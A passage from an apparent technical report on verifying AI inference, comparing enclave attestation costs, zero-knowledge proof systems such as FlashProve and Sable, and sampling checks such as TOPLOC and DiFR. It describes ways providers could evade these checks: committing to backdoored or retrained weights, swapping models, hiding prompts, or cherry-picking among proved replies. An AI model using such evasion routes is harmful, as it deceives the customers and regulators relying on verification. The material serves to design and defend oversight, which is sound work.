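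Hash-based commitments avoid both the setup problem and the quantum problem. In Ligero, the provider arranges its numbers in a grid and extends each row with an error-correcting code, which spreads any change over many positions. The provider then publishes a root hash of the columns. The verifier asks for a random combination of the rows and checks it against a few random columns. A false combination differs from the true one in many columns, so a small sample almost always exposes it. The zkml reading list describes Remainder, a prover from Modulus Labs, as pairing GKR with Ligero. Its published application is to decision forests, a much simpler kind of model.

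| Commitment or proof system | Used in | Secret setup | Known quantum attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groth16 | General-purpose proofs | Yes, for each circuit | Yes |
| KZG | PLONK | Yes, once for many circuits | Yes |
| Hyrax | zkLLM | No | Yes |
| IPA | NanoZK | No | Yes |
| Ligero | Remainder | No | No |

Hash-based proofs are usually larger because they include the sampled columns and their hash paths. The extra size is probably worth accepting for a proof that must hold up for decades.

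A customer can't tell from the weight commitment alone whether a proof system is hash-based. NanoZK identifies the weights by a root hash, which a quantum computer would not break, but it proves statements about them with IPA, so someone who could compute discrete logarithms could forge the proof without breaking the hash. Every system in the table also replaces the verifier's questions with a hash, which assumes that the provider can't steer the hash function's output. Hash-based systems therefore rely only on hash functions, while the others also rely on a second kind of cryptography.

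## What attestation and proofs cost for large models

Running a model in an enclave slows it by a few per cent if the provider tunes the software well. Proving every answer with the fastest published system takes roughly 70 to 95 times as much GPU time as the model needs to process the same text as input. Both figures date from 2026 and depend on the researchers' choice of baseline.

### Attested inference on one Blackwell server

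Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight B200 GPUs, which belong to the generation after Hopper. They ran each workload twice on the same machine, once in a TDX enclave with the GPUs in confidential mode and once in an ordinary virtual machine. Both runs used the same disks, GPUs and copy of the model, because small differences in set-up can outweigh the effect being measured. In one early run without proper controls, the performance loss appeared to be 16% on a workload that actually loses 2%.

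The main test model was MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights. A mixture-of-experts model divides most of its weights into groups called experts and uses only a few experts for each token.

| Workload | Loss of throughput in confidential mode |
|---|---|
| Inference on one GPU, tuned software | Under 1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on four GPUs, tuned | About 1.5% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, tuned | About 3% |
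| Inference with untuned software, or with long prompts and short answers | 30–40% |
| Training on eight GPUs | 10–13% |

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential AI, which sells confidential inference, so a low figure helps their business. But they also published the 30–40% losses, and anyone with the same hardware can repeat the paired runs. They did not measure how long attestation takes or how long a confidential virtual machine takes to start.

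### Why the cost lies in communication

Confidential mode barely slows the GPU's arithmetic. Phala engineers Yin and Wang multiplied large matrices on a B300 at 99.8% of normal speed. The GPU protects its memory by controlling access rather than encrypting every byte, so a program that stays on the GPU loses little speed.

The delay arises when data or commands pass between the CPU's enclave and the GPU. The GPU can't read the enclave's private memory, so the driver has to encrypt the data and pass it through a shared buffer. On the B300, transfers to the GPU fell from 55 gigabytes per second to 11. Each transfer also adds a fixed delay, however little data it carries. Asad and Grunseid found that sending a single command to the B200 took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode.

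A language model incurs this overhead often because it writes one token at a time. Asad and Grunseid built a small test program that imitates the work for one round of tokens, which takes about 181 commands. When the CPU sent the commands one by one, a round took 2.64 milliseconds in normal mode and 6.36 in confidential mode, or 2.41 times as long. They then recorded all the commands once and had the GPU replay the recording, a standard technique called a CUDA graph. With replay, a round took 2.50 milliseconds in normal mode and 2.59 in confidential mode, a difference of 4%.

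Confidential mode causes a second slowdown in models spread over several GPUs, because it encrypts the results that the GPUs exchange. The slowdown grows with the amount of data exchanged. An operator can reduce it by using no more GPUs than the model needs. On MiniMax-M2.7, four B200s delivered 94% of the throughput of eight and lost half as much to encryption. Training loses 10–13% because it makes the GPUs exchange far more data than inference does.

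The slowdown also depends on the length of the answers. The encrypted exchanges delay the GPUs most while the model processes the prompt, because while it generates the answer, the GPUs already spend much of their time waiting for their own memory. A service that reads long documents and replies with one word will therefore slow down more than a chatbot.

### A second study with higher figures

Yin and Wang measured losses of 13–27% on Blackwell servers. They used vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models, and found that one of its standard optimisations slows it down in confidential mode. vLLM normally copies finished tokens back to the CPU while it prepares the next step. This overlap saves about 3 milliseconds per step in normal mode, but in confidential mode the copies have to queue, and trying to overlap them adds about 4 milliseconds.

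Switching the feature off, which takes one setting, recovered 57% of the lost speed on the B300. A patch of about 30 lines recovered up to 92% under heavy load, but Yin and Wang had to return the hardware before they could repeat the result. If that result holds, the 13–22% loss they give for models without experts would shrink to 1–2%, which matches the B200 benchmark.

The two teams independently reached the same diagnosis. Asad and Grunseid used different serving software, SGLang, and lost 35–39% on one GPU to a similar overlap feature. Phala also sells confidential inference, so both teams have a commercial interest, and most of Yin and Wang's figures come from single runs. Still, the agreement about the cause makes it believable that an operator who knows to look for it could lose only 1–3%. An operator who installs the standard software and leaves it unchanged should expect to lose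 ten times as much.

Confidential mode can also slow a service's startup. Loading GPT-OSS-120B onto a B300 took 287 seconds with the standard loader and 8.4 seconds with one that Yin and Wang wrote for confidential mode. Users returning to a stored conversation waited more than twice as long for the first new token until the researchers changed the scheduling.

The problem may grow with each generation of chips. The same vLLM software lost about 10% on an RTX Pro 6000 and about 26% on the B300, a faster Blackwell GPU. Faster chips finish the arithmetic sooner, but the encrypted path to the CPU is about as slow as before, so it takes up a larger share of the time.

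### Chips that can't attest

NVIDIA GPUs older than the Hopper generation have no confidential mode. Song adds that GPU attestation doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, AI chips that the companies designed for their own data centres. But Google's announcement of Private AI Compute describes an attested service that runs on TPUs.

Large providers may serve one model from several kinds of chip. If some of those chips can't attest, the provider has to use the others for customers who want evidence, which limits its capacity for those customers. Proofs avoid this problem because the verifier doesn't need to know which chip did the work.

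### Proofs before FlashProve

In 2024, zkLLM took 803 seconds to prove one pass through a model with 13 billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) reports that a rerun of the public code on a somewhat different GPU took 47.8 seconds per layer with an input of 2,048 tokens. For 32 layers, that comes to about 25.5 minutes, 1.9 times the original figure.

*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (February 2026) describes proofs as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference and therefore infeasible for large models. When Attestable launched in August with $20 million from investors, it likewise said that practical zero-knowledge proofs had been considered impossible, according to noze.

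In November 2025, Yunxiao Wang applied a proof system to DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. The prover ran on CPUs. Wang called the work computationally intensive and hoped that a GPU version would be several orders of magnitude faster.

In the published systems that *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* compares, proving takes between 0.02 and 0.9 seconds per token. Running times without a proof are available for only two of them, and their slowdowns range from about ten to a thousand times. The models differ so much in size that these ranges are a poor guide to how long proving would take for a large model.

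### How FlashProve reached 400 billion weights

Anthropic published FlashProve on 2 November 2026. Its Frontier Red Team built the system with researchers from EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. The code is open source, and the team formally verified the protocol with a proof assistant.

FlashProve is a hash-based proof system, like Ligero and StarkWare's systems for checking blockchain transactions. It proves inference on an integer version of the model, using tables for functions such as softmax, and hides the weights with random masks.

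*Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026) attributes the speed to three choices. The first exploits the structure of the test model, Llama 4 Maverick, an open mixture-of-experts model. It uses only about 17 billion of its 400 billion weights for any one token, and the prover's work grows with the number of weights used. A model of the same size without experts would take more than 20 times as long both to prove and to run, so the ratio of proving time to running time might not change much.

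The prover also works on finished text, as DeepProve does, so it can process all the tokens of many requests at once.

Third, FlashProve keeps the model's weights in the server's main memory and sends them to the GPU one layer at a time, because at four bits per weight they take up about 200 gigabytes and an H100 has only 80. It therefore needs only one H100, along with 24 processor cores and about 290 gigabytes of main memory.

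With 24 requests of 1,024 tokens in a batch, this machine proves about 111 tokens per second and finishes the batch in 221 to 226 seconds. A single request runs at only 17.4 tokens per second. Increasing the batch to 64 requests raises the speed only to 123 tokens per second and makes the program unreliable on an 80-gigabyte card.

The provider needs about 39 minutes to commit to the weights, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). One commitment covers about 16 million requests. Its use is limited because it has to keep the weights hidden however many proofs the provider makes from it. *Sable* puts the limit at 688,127 batches, which would keep a single H100 busy for almost five years.

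For each request the customer downloads an 18.78-megabyte proof, compared with 101 kilobytes for zkGPT's proof of a much smaller model. The customer also downloads 6.5 megabytes once for the commitment. Checking each proof takes about 17 seconds on 24 processor threads and 21 seconds on one, so an ordinary laptop should be nearly as fast as a server.

These results disprove the claim that proofs can't be produced for models of this size. They also put the overhead below a hundred times, compared with thousands of times in the February paper. According to Razzaq, earlier open-source systems were orders of magnitude slower on the same model.

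### What the multiple compares

Pogorelec puts the overhead at about 72 times per GPU, and about 94 times at the heaviest load tested. The baseline is vLLM running the same model on eight H100s in FP8, an 8-bit number format. Song, citing FlashProve's technical report, gives nearly the same range, 71 to 93 times, and specifies that the baseline is prefill, the pass in which a model processes many known tokens at once.

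Prefill takes less GPU time per token than writing an answer, because a GPU can process thousands of prompt tokens together but has to go through the model's weights again for every new token it writes. The prefill baseline is 72 times as fast as FlashProve, or about 8,000 tokens per second on each GPU. A provider whose models mostly write long answers gets fewer tokens per second from each GPU, so a proof would multiply its costs by less than 72.

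The figure of 111 tokens per second counts every token in the text, including the prompt. Under FlashProve's default policy, each proof checks only one token of the answer, showing that the model assigns that token the highest probability given the preceding text. *Sable* points this out in its comparison of the two systems. A batch of 24 proofs therefore confirms 24 answer tokens in nearly four minutes. Checking a 500-token answer this way would take 500 proofs and about 77 minutes of GPU time.

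FlashProve has an optional policy that checks every token of a stored answer in one proof. This policy is less strict than requiring the most likely token each time, so the provider has more freedom to change individual words.

Neither policy checks sampling. Most chatbots draw each token at random from several likely ones, and FlashProve can't show that the provider drew fairly. A provider can also cut an answer short, and the shortened answer will pass as complete.

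The length limit may be the most serious restriction in practice. A proof covers at most 1,024 tokens, or roughly 750 English words, including both the prompt and the answer. A long hidden prompt could leave no room for the customer's question, and an agent that reads a contract would exceed the limit many times over.

*Sable* shows that proofs can overcome several of these limits. Its proofs cover whole answers, including how the model sampled each token and where the answer stops, for texts of up to 16,384 tokens. But it handles smaller models and doesn't hide the weights.

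| | FlashProve | *Sable* |
|---|---|---|
| Largest model tested | 400 billion weights, 17 billion active | About 32 billion weights, all active |
| Hardware | One H100 | One RTX Pro 6000 |
| Longest text | 1,024 tokens | 16,384 tokens |
| Speed | 111 tokens per second in batches of 24 | 44 tokens per second for one text of 4,096 tokens |
| Overhead | 72–94 times prefill in vLLM | 41–50 times its own integer engine |
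| Answer tokens checked | One by default, or all under a looser criterion | All, including random sampling |
| Hides the weights | Yes | No |
| Size of proof | 18.78 MB per request | About 141 MB for 4,096 tokens |
| Time to check | 21 seconds on one thread | 19 seconds on one core |

The two overheads are measured against different baselines, so the lower figure doesn't mean *Sable* is the cheaper system. At 6.4 cents for a 4,096-token request, *Sable* costs about $15.60 per million tokens.

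Longer texts also take more time per token to prove. *Sable* proves four separate texts of 4,096 tokens in 253 seconds, but takes 398 seconds for one text of 16,384 tokens, the same total. Attention takes up a growing share of the work as texts get longer, reaching about half at 16,384 tokens. FlashProve would presumably slow down similarly if its developers raised its limit on text length.

### A bill for a million tokens

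At 110 tokens per second, FlashProve takes about 2.5 hours to prove a million tokens on one H100. Assuming an H100 rents for $3 an hour, the proofs cost about $7.60. Processing the same text without proofs costs 1/72 as much, or about 10.5 cents.

| Item | GPU time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Processing the text (prefill) | 2.1 minutes | 10.5 cents |
| Attestation, at 3% | 4 seconds | 0.3 cents |
| Proofs of all requests | 2.5 hours | $7.60 |
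| Proofs of 1% of requests | 91 seconds | 7.6 cents |

A proof thus adds about 2,400 times as much overhead as an attestation (72 / 0.03). If badly tuned software raises the attestation overhead to 30%, the ratio falls to 240.

The result also depends on the baseline. Suppose writing a token takes five times as much GPU time as reading one, and the million tokens are all answers. The ordinary cost rises to about 53 cents and the attestation to 1.6 cents, but the proofs still cost $7.60 because the prover always works on finished text. The overhead of the proofs drops to 14 times the ordinary cost, and they cost about 480 times as much as the attestation.

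Proving a random 1% of requests raises the provider's computing bill by around 70%, instead of the 7,200% for proving every request. Sampling gives no certainty about any single answer outside the sample, so it suits a verifier who cares about the service as a whole.

The verifier also needs bandwidth and processor time to check proofs. A million tokens in requests of 1,024 tokens produce 977 proofs, which add up to 18 gigabytes of downloads and almost six hours of checking on a single processor thread. With attestation, the customer's software checks a few signatures and hashes for each connection.

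The bill is based on the assumptions that every request fills its 1,024 tokens and that the optional policy for whole answers costs about the same as the default. If the provider had to prove each answer token separately, each proof would take 9.2 seconds of GPU time and cost about 0.8 cents, so proving a 500-token answer would cost $3.84.

### How long the evidence takes

The customer can get an attestation before sending the prompt, usually within seconds, as Miller's registry showed. If the check fails, the customer has disclosed nothing. If it passes, the customer's software can reuse the result for the rest of the connection.

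A proof always comes after the answer. With FlashProve, proving a full batch takes nearly four minutes, and checking the proof adds 17 to 21 seconds. A request that arrives just after a batch has started may have to wait for that batch to finish, so the total delay on one GPU can approach eight minutes.

A provider can pay more to get a proof sooner by proving a request separately. At 17.4 tokens per second, proving 1,024 tokens takes 59 seconds and costs about 5 cents. Including the check, the customer has an answer it can rely on after about 80 seconds. *Sable* takes a little under two minutes for 4,096 tokens, plus download time for a much larger file.

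Even a fast proof would not protect the purchasing agent in case (b). The proof can show which model wrote the supplier's last message, but the supplier can switch models before reading the purchasing agent's next message, which may contain the price limit.

### What is affordable now

A provider can attest all its traffic with only 1–3% overhead if its chips support attestation and somebody tunes the software. The main expense is engineering work, such as measuring the weights and publishing reproducible code. Venice's gaps show that companies don't always do this work even when they have the hardware.

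Proving all traffic is too expensive for an ordinary service. A provider with a million requests a day, each of 1,024 tokens, would need about 107 H100s running continuously to generate the proofs. The same GPUs could process the text of more than 70 such services. A provider that sells tokens for a dollar per million can't absorb another $7.60 per million for proofs, and few customers would pay that to verify which model wrote a summary.

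Proofs are affordable for single answers and for samples. Five cents adds little to the cost of a medical opinion or a security review, and the customer can usually wait 80 seconds for the proof. An outside evaluator in case (c) could have a developer prove a sample of 10,000 requests a month for about $77 of GPU time. That is little compared with what the evaluation itself is likely to cost, and the developer could run the proofs overnight.

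Price is no longer the main obstacle for these uses. The text must fit into 1,024 tokens, the provider must serve a model that matches the integer version, and somebody must offer the service. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Anthropic calling the work "intermediate progress". The Ukrainian article *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor any other laboratory plans to deploy it.

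## What a valid proof leaves unproved

According to *Sable*, a cryptographic proof is the only evidence about inference whose guarantee rests on cryptographic assumptions alone. That is true of the exact statement that the provider proves, but most verifiers want to know more than this statement contains. If $c$ is the published commitment and $F$ is the integer version of the model's architecture, the statement is

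$$\text{the provider knows weights } W \text{ with } \mathrm{Com}(W) = c \text{ and } F(W, x) = y.$$

A valid proof does not establish who chose the weights $W$, whether the service normally runs the proved function $F$ or a floating-point model, which machine did the work, or who wrote the hidden parts of the input $x$. The verifier also has to trust that its own checking program is correct.

### Whose weights are behind the commitment

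The provider chooses which weights to commit to. It could commit to a copy from before the model's safety training, or to one retrained to recommend certain products. Every proof would still be valid, because every answer would come from those weights. In most systems the verifier knows the architecture, but two models with the same architecture can behave very differently. *Hollow-LLM Attack* (Gong, Liu and Li, 2026) showed that a provider with secret weights can exploit this and still produce valid proofs.

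A commitment becomes useful once somebody links it to a model that people know something about. For an open model, the published files provide the link. Anyone can recompute *Sable*'s root hash, because its conversion program always turns the same published weights into the same integer version. FlashProve's hiding commitment includes random data, so even a customer who has the right weights can't recompute it. The provider would have to disclose that data or prove the match separately.

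The developer of a closed model can sign the commitment and publish it under the model's name. A router in case (a) would then need proofs that match the developer's commitment, which it can't produce by running a cheaper model. The customer still has to trust that the developer committed to the right weights, which is acceptable if the router is the only suspect.

In case (c) the developer is the suspect, so an evaluation has to provide the link. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed that a developer prove its model's outputs on a whole test set and package the proofs into a certificate. A customer can then check whether a later answer comes with a proof for the same commitment. The evaluator should choose the questions after the developer has published the commitment, because otherwise the developer could commit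 to weights trained on the test. FlashProve's default policy checks a single token, so it suits multiple-choice tests, where the answer is a single letter. At its published speed, one H100 could prove the answers to 1,000 questions in about two and a half hours.

A behavioural test measures only the behaviour its questions bring out. An auditor with access to the weights can also retrain the model to look for hidden abilities. The auditor then recomputes the commitment from the files it has examined and signs it together with the findings. Customers have to trust the auditor, but one audit serves all of them. Showing the weights to an outsider is risky for the developer, so the audit would probably take place on the developer's premises.

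The link between a commitment and an evaluation breaks whenever the developer updates the weights, because the new weights need a new commitment and a new evaluation. With FlashProve it can break even if the weights stay the same, because each commitment covers a limited number of requests. A service that answers a million requests a day would need a new commitment every 16 days. The new commitment contains fresh random data, so it looks unrelated to the old one. Unless the provider also proves that both contain the same weights, customers can't tell whether the evaluation still applies. *Sable*'s root hash and the commitment that Song designed have no such limit. In any of these systems, a public log of commitments would help to expose a provider that gave the evaluator one commitment and its customers another.

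### The integer version and the model in service

The provider may prove statements about an integer version of a model while serving a floating-point version, and the two don't always produce the same words. On WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, *Sable*'s integer version of Qwen2.5-32B and the 16-bit original agree on the most likely next token at 86.3% of positions. FlashProve's integer version disagrees with the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another.

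Answer quality falls much less. *Sable*'s integer versions of two Qwen3 models score within 1.6 percentage points of the originals on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and within 1.7 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Many of the disagreements are presumably between equally suitable words. FlashProve's developers ran no such tests, so the loss of quality in their version is unknown.

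However, a strict proof of an answer is impossible if even one token differs from what the integer version would have chosen. At a disagreement rate of 6.8%, a 500-token answer would contain about 34 such tokens. The real number is probably lower, because a model's top choice of token should be clearer in its own answers than in text someone else wrote.

Suppose the floating-point model gives "increase" a probability of 40.1% and "reduce" 40.0%, and rounding reverses the order in the integer version. The service sends "increase". The provider would have to prove that the integer version ranks "increase" first. Because that is false, a sound system gives the provider no way to prove it, even though the provider used the right weights and did nothing wrong. Song expects this to happen on long texts and whenever two tokens are nearly tied. Floating-point results also vary with the number of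 requests that a GPU handles together, so the provider may not get the same answer twice even from its own model.

The provider can avoid the problem by serving the integer version, as *Sable* requires. Every honest answer within the system's limits then has a proof. The provider needs a fast program to serve that version, and evaluators have to test the integer version instead of the original, since the proof doesn't refer to the original weights. Alternatively, the verifier can accept tokens other than the integer version's top-ranked token, as it does under FlashProve's optional policy. Song's design instead checks the floating-point computation itself, within a tolerance.

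### What a missing proof gives away

If honest providers sometimes fail to produce a proof, a verifier can't tell an honest failure from cheating. A customer who excuses no missing proofs will end up accusing honest providers, but one who excuses them for 5% of answers lets the provider use a cheaper model for that 5% and blame rounding errors.

A visible failure to produce a proof can also leak secrets. Zero knowledge hides what a proof might otherwise reveal about the weights, but it doesn't hide the absence of a proof. In the example above, the customer would learn from a failure that two tokens were almost tied, which depends on the weights and any hidden prompt.

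An outsider can collect such hints. Suppose a competitor wants to know which of two hidden prompts a service uses, and has found a type of question on which proofs fail 1% of the time with the first prompt and never with the second. If the service uses the first, the chance of at least one failure in $n$ independent questions is

$$1 - 0.99^n,$$

which is about 95% for $n = 300$. A competitor who sees no failure in 300 questions can be fairly confident that the service uses the second prompt. Song argues that any rate of numerical failures above zero allows this kind of test if the outsider asks enough questions.

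Each failure reveals very little, so reconstructing billions of weights this way seems far-fetched. Hidden prompts and number formats are more realistic targets, because an outsider only has to choose among a few guesses. Song aims for at most one honest failure in about a million responses. Song also requires that a proof's size and arrival time not depend on secrets, since a proof that always comes late for certain questions would leak information in the same way.

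### Which machine, when, and what else was running

Song describes a proof of inference as evidence that the provider has a valid record of the computation. The provider could have produced that record on any machine, in any country, even hours after the customer received the answer.

A provider might let a small model draft the answer and then run the committed model once over the finished text. If the committed model would have chosen every token of the draft, the customer gets the same answer it would have written alone, so most customers have no reason to care which model drafted it. Song counts this as legitimate, and many services already use the same method, called speculative decoding, to answer faster.

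The time of the computation matters more, because a provider could send an old answer with its old proof. In Song's design, the customer adds a nonce of at least 128 bits to each request and the proof covers it, so the provider must have made the proof after the customer chose the nonce. A public time stamp shows the latest time the proof could have been made.

*Sable* also derives the random numbers for sampling from the customer's nonce, so the provider can't keep resampling until it gets an answer it prefers. Song's design is weaker here because the provider contributes its own random number, and the guarantee doesn't cover a provider that tries several.

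An attestation, unlike a proof, concerns a particular machine. According to noze, it shows that the computation happened inside a measured environment. An inspector who requires the measured software to load only approved models can tell what that enclave is able to run, though the operator may still have other enclaves and machines.

The difference is decisive in case (d). Constantin suggests that regulators could use FlashProve to check that a provider's chips are serving approved models. Proofs can show that approved models could have produced the answers a regulator sees, but not what the chips do the rest of the time. A state with 1,000 servers could use one to prove 10,000 permitted answers while the other 999 trained a forbidden model. An inspector has to account for nearly all the computing in the building. Proofs could explain part of it, but the inspector would need other evidence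 for the rest.

### Who can read the prompt

A zero-knowledge proof does nothing to hide the prompt from the provider, and Song assumes that a dishonest provider holds all user data.

In case (b), the supplier could run the named model, provide a valid proof for every message, and still have an employee read the purchasing agent's price limit from the server's memory. The model's good record of keeping confidences would not help, because the leak would not come from the model. Closing every other gap in this section would not prevent it.

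An enclave can hide the prompt from the operator, as long as nobody has tampered with the hardware. A supplier could offer both an attestation and a cryptographic proof, but the prover uses the full record of the run, including the prompt, so it would also have to run inside an enclave to keep the prompt hidden.

### Errors in the verifier

The mathematics of a proof system can be correct while the program that checks the proofs has a bug. For example, the programmer might omit the output from the Fiat–Shamir hash. Tests with honest proofs would not reveal this mistake, because honest proofs pass either way, so testers also have to try false ones. Song's prototype passed 14 cheating tests.

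Claude helped build FlashProve, and its choices can be hard to audit, as Constantin reports. The developers therefore wrote the system's main guarantees as theorems in Lean, a proof assistant. In Lean, a person or an AI writes a theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program called the kernel checks every step.

The theorems concern completeness, soundness and zero knowledge. Completeness means that the verifier accepts an honest provider's proof. Pogorelec describes two verifiers, a fast one in C++ for daily use and a slow one in Lean. The Lean theorems show that the slow verifier accepts only statements that the soundness theorem covers. When the developers tested the fast verifier against the slow one, both gave the same result on every test proof. A customer who can wait, or who is in a dispute, could run the slow verifier instead of relying on the C++ one.

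FlashProve exists as a protocol in the paper, a protocol in Lean and the code that runs, and its developers don't promise that the three match. Somebody has to read the Lean statements and compare them by hand, with the help of an interactive tool the developers provide. The program that produces the proofs has not been formally verified. A bug there can't make a correct verifier accept a false answer, but it could leak the weights, for example by using the same random mask twice, so the risk falls mainly on the model's developer.

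The statements must be compared carefully because a theorem can be true and still worthless. Song gives an example from an earlier version of FlashProve-Next, which recorded the computation with short digests that each matched a vast number of different records. The claim that a consistent record exists was therefore trivially true, whatever the provider had done, and Lean would have accepted a proof of it. The useful claim is that the provider knows such a record, which is harder to state and prove.

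Rahul Dalal, one of FlashProve's developers, had already used Claude to formalise VEIL, an earlier protocol that adds zero knowledge to hash-based proof systems. In *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, he calls the result strong evidence that the theorems follow from their assumptions, but no substitute for thorough peer review. The accompanying *Formal Verification Audit Document* by Dalal, Hemo and colleagues places each definition in the paper beside its Lean version, because only human readers can confirm that the two match.

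A formal verification also depends on its assumptions. The Ethereum Foundation examined one for SP1, a system that proves the execution of ordinary programs. The verification covered the soundness of certain machine instructions, although one description had referred to correctness. It assumed that certain lookup tables were correct and that memory behaved consistently.

Lean itself can fail. Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) mentions a soundness bug in Lean and advises readers to test AI-written Lean code before relying on it. Readers can easily search the code for the word "sorry", which marks a step that the author skipped, and for extra axioms, which are assumptions that Lean accepts without proof. Song reports no "sorry" and only standard axioms in the 696 declarations behind FlashProve-Next, but these checks don't show that a theorem states what its author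 meant.

Researchers can now close the gap between theorem and running code, at least for some programs. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) proved security properties of the unmodified machine code of the library behind the messaging app Signal. Their AI agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean proofs, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor rules that people have to trust. The same approach could in principle cover FlashProve's C++ verifier. People would still have a long document to read, but it would be far shorter than the proof.

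### Prompts, tools and agent software

A provider that neither shows the verifier its hidden prompt nor commits to it can change the prompt for every request. In case (b), the supplier could take a model with a clean record and instruct it to find out the other side's price limit. The weights would still match the commitment, and the proof would be valid.

Song's remedy is a single published identifier that covers the weights, the hidden prompts, the templates that turn a conversation into tokens, the sampling rule and the rules for stopping. Each proof then shows, without revealing the prompt, that the run used the committed one. The provider pads the prompt to a fixed length to hide its size. After editing the prompt, the provider must publish a new identifier but can keep its commitment to the weights. Customers can see that something has changed but not what. As with the weights, an unchanged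 commitment shows only that the prompt has stayed the same, and an evaluator must read the prompt to judge whether it is harmless.

Tool results raise a different problem because they come from outside the model. Suppose the supplier's agent looks up the price of steel, and the supplier's server returns a false figure. The provider can still prove that the model reasoned correctly from that figure. Song excludes the truth of tool results from the guarantee. If the price comes from an exchange, the exchange could sign it and the purchasing agent could check the signature. Text from other models, such as a summary of hidden reasoning, needs a commitment to those models as well.

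An agent also includes ordinary software that decides when to call the model and what to do with its replies. The supplier's program could request five replies, obtain a valid proof for each, and send only the one that suits the supplier best. The purchasing agent would see one genuine reply and have no sign of the other four. To rule this out, the supplier could attest the program in an enclave or prove its execution with a general-purpose system such as SP1. That should take far less computing than proving the model, because the program does little arithmetic of its own. The purchasing agent would then compare the program's hash with the hash of a version whose code someone on the buyer's side has read.

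## Cheaper checks by sampling and recomputation

Few customers will pay for a full proof of every answer, but a verifier can check a random part instead: some of the requests, some of the steps behind one answer, or both. If a share $\sigma$ of the items is bad and the verifier checks $k$ of them at random, it finds at least one bad item with probability

$$1-(1-\sigma)^k.$$

If half the items are bad, ten random checks miss all the bad ones about once in a thousand tries. If 1% are bad, ten checks miss them all about nine times out of ten. Sampling can therefore detect widespread cheating with few checks, but it is poor at detecting rare cheating.

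A verifier that has the model's weights can rerun the model itself, while one that lacks them can compare several providers that run the same model, or make one provider open random parts of a record it has committed to.

### Why honest reruns disagree

Two honest runs of the same model often give different results because rounding errors depend on the order in which numbers are added. Suppose a chip keeps three digits. If it adds 0.4 to 100, it rounds 100.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and adding that to 100 gives 100.8, which rounds to 101.

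The order of additions, and therefore the rounding, depends on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, the software version and the number of requests each GPU handles at once. Processing a finished text in one pass also rounds differently from generating it token by token. A tiny difference can change one token, and every later token then depends on the changed text. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment that ran one prompt 1,000 times through a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The runs produced 80 different answers, even though the model always chose the most likely token.

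Engineers can remove much of this variation on fixed hardware by using software that always adds numbers in the same order. But providers often mix GPU types and software, so a verifier usually has to tolerate some difference. A wider tolerance makes it easier for a small change to the model to pass as noise.

### TOPLOC: a fingerprint of the run

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) has the provider save a fingerprint while the model generates text. The fingerprint comes from the last hidden state, the list of numbers from which the model predicts its next token. The provider keeps only the 128 largest values for every 32 tokens, because rounding disturbs small values most. For example, when two nearly equal numbers cancel, the result may be exactly zero in one run and a small remainder in another.

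TOPLOC treats each value and its position as a point. It finds a polynomial that passes through all 128 points, just as one straight line passes through any two points, and stores the polynomial's 128 coefficients at two bytes each. Storing the values and positions directly would take six bytes per point. The complete fingerprint takes 258 bytes, compared with 262 kilobytes for the full hidden states.

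The verifier feeds the finished text through its own copy of the model in a single pass. It finds the largest values in the resulting hidden state, evaluates the provider's polynomial at those positions, and checks whether the results nearly match those values. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text.

Ong and colleagues tested TOPLOC on three open models, and it detected every change of model, prompt or number format they tried, with no false alarms. However, they list 8-bit inference among its limitations, and Karvonen and colleagues report that its single fixed threshold fails to detect minor changes such as quantization.

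A fingerprint shows that running the model over the text gives these numbers. That would also be true if someone else had written the text, so the fingerprint doesn't show how the provider chose the words.

### DiFR: the same random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues check the choice of words by having the provider and the verifier use the same random seed. Many servers choose a token by adding a random number to each token's score and taking the highest total. With the seed, the verifier can reproduce the random numbers. If $\ell_i$ is the model's score for token $i$, $g_i$ the random number and $T$ the temperature, which sets how much chance influences the choice, the total is

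$$z_i = \ell_i + T g_i.$$

The verifier runs the model once over the finished text and computes these totals at every position. It then compares its own top token $\hat t$ with the token $t^*$ that the provider sent:

$$\delta = z_{\hat t} - z_{t^*}.$$

If the provider's token matches the verifier's, $\delta$ is zero. If the verifier's totals are 12.31 for "steel" and 12.30 for "iron", and the provider sent "iron", $\delta$ is 0.01, which rounding could explain. A gap of 3 would be suspicious. The verifier averages $\delta$ over many tokens, capping very large gaps so that one odd token doesn't dominate, and compares the average with a threshold set from honest runs on trusted machines.

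This method, Token-DiFR, requires no extra data from the provider except the seed. In honest runs, more than 98% of the tokens match exactly.

In a second method, Activation-DiFR, the provider multiplies a hidden state of several thousand numbers by a random matrix. This compresses the state to a fingerprint of a few numbers while roughly preserving distances between states. The verifier recomputes the hidden state, compresses it with the same matrix, and measures the distance between the two fingerprints. Activation-DiFR needs 25–75% less data than TOPLOC for the same accuracy. It doesn't need a shared seed for choosing tokens but, like TOPLOC, can't check how the provider chose them.

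Karvonen and colleagues tested three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights. They ran each model in nine configurations and generated about a million tokens in each. The honest configurations used different GPUs and serving software. The table gives the approximate number of output tokens needed for reliable detection.

| Change | Token-DiFR | Activation-DiFR |
|---|---|---|
| Weights rounded to 4 bits | 300 | 2 |
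| Stored attention data rounded to 8 bits | 1,000–5,000 | 4 on Llama 3.1 8B, 16–20 on Qwen3-30B-A3B |
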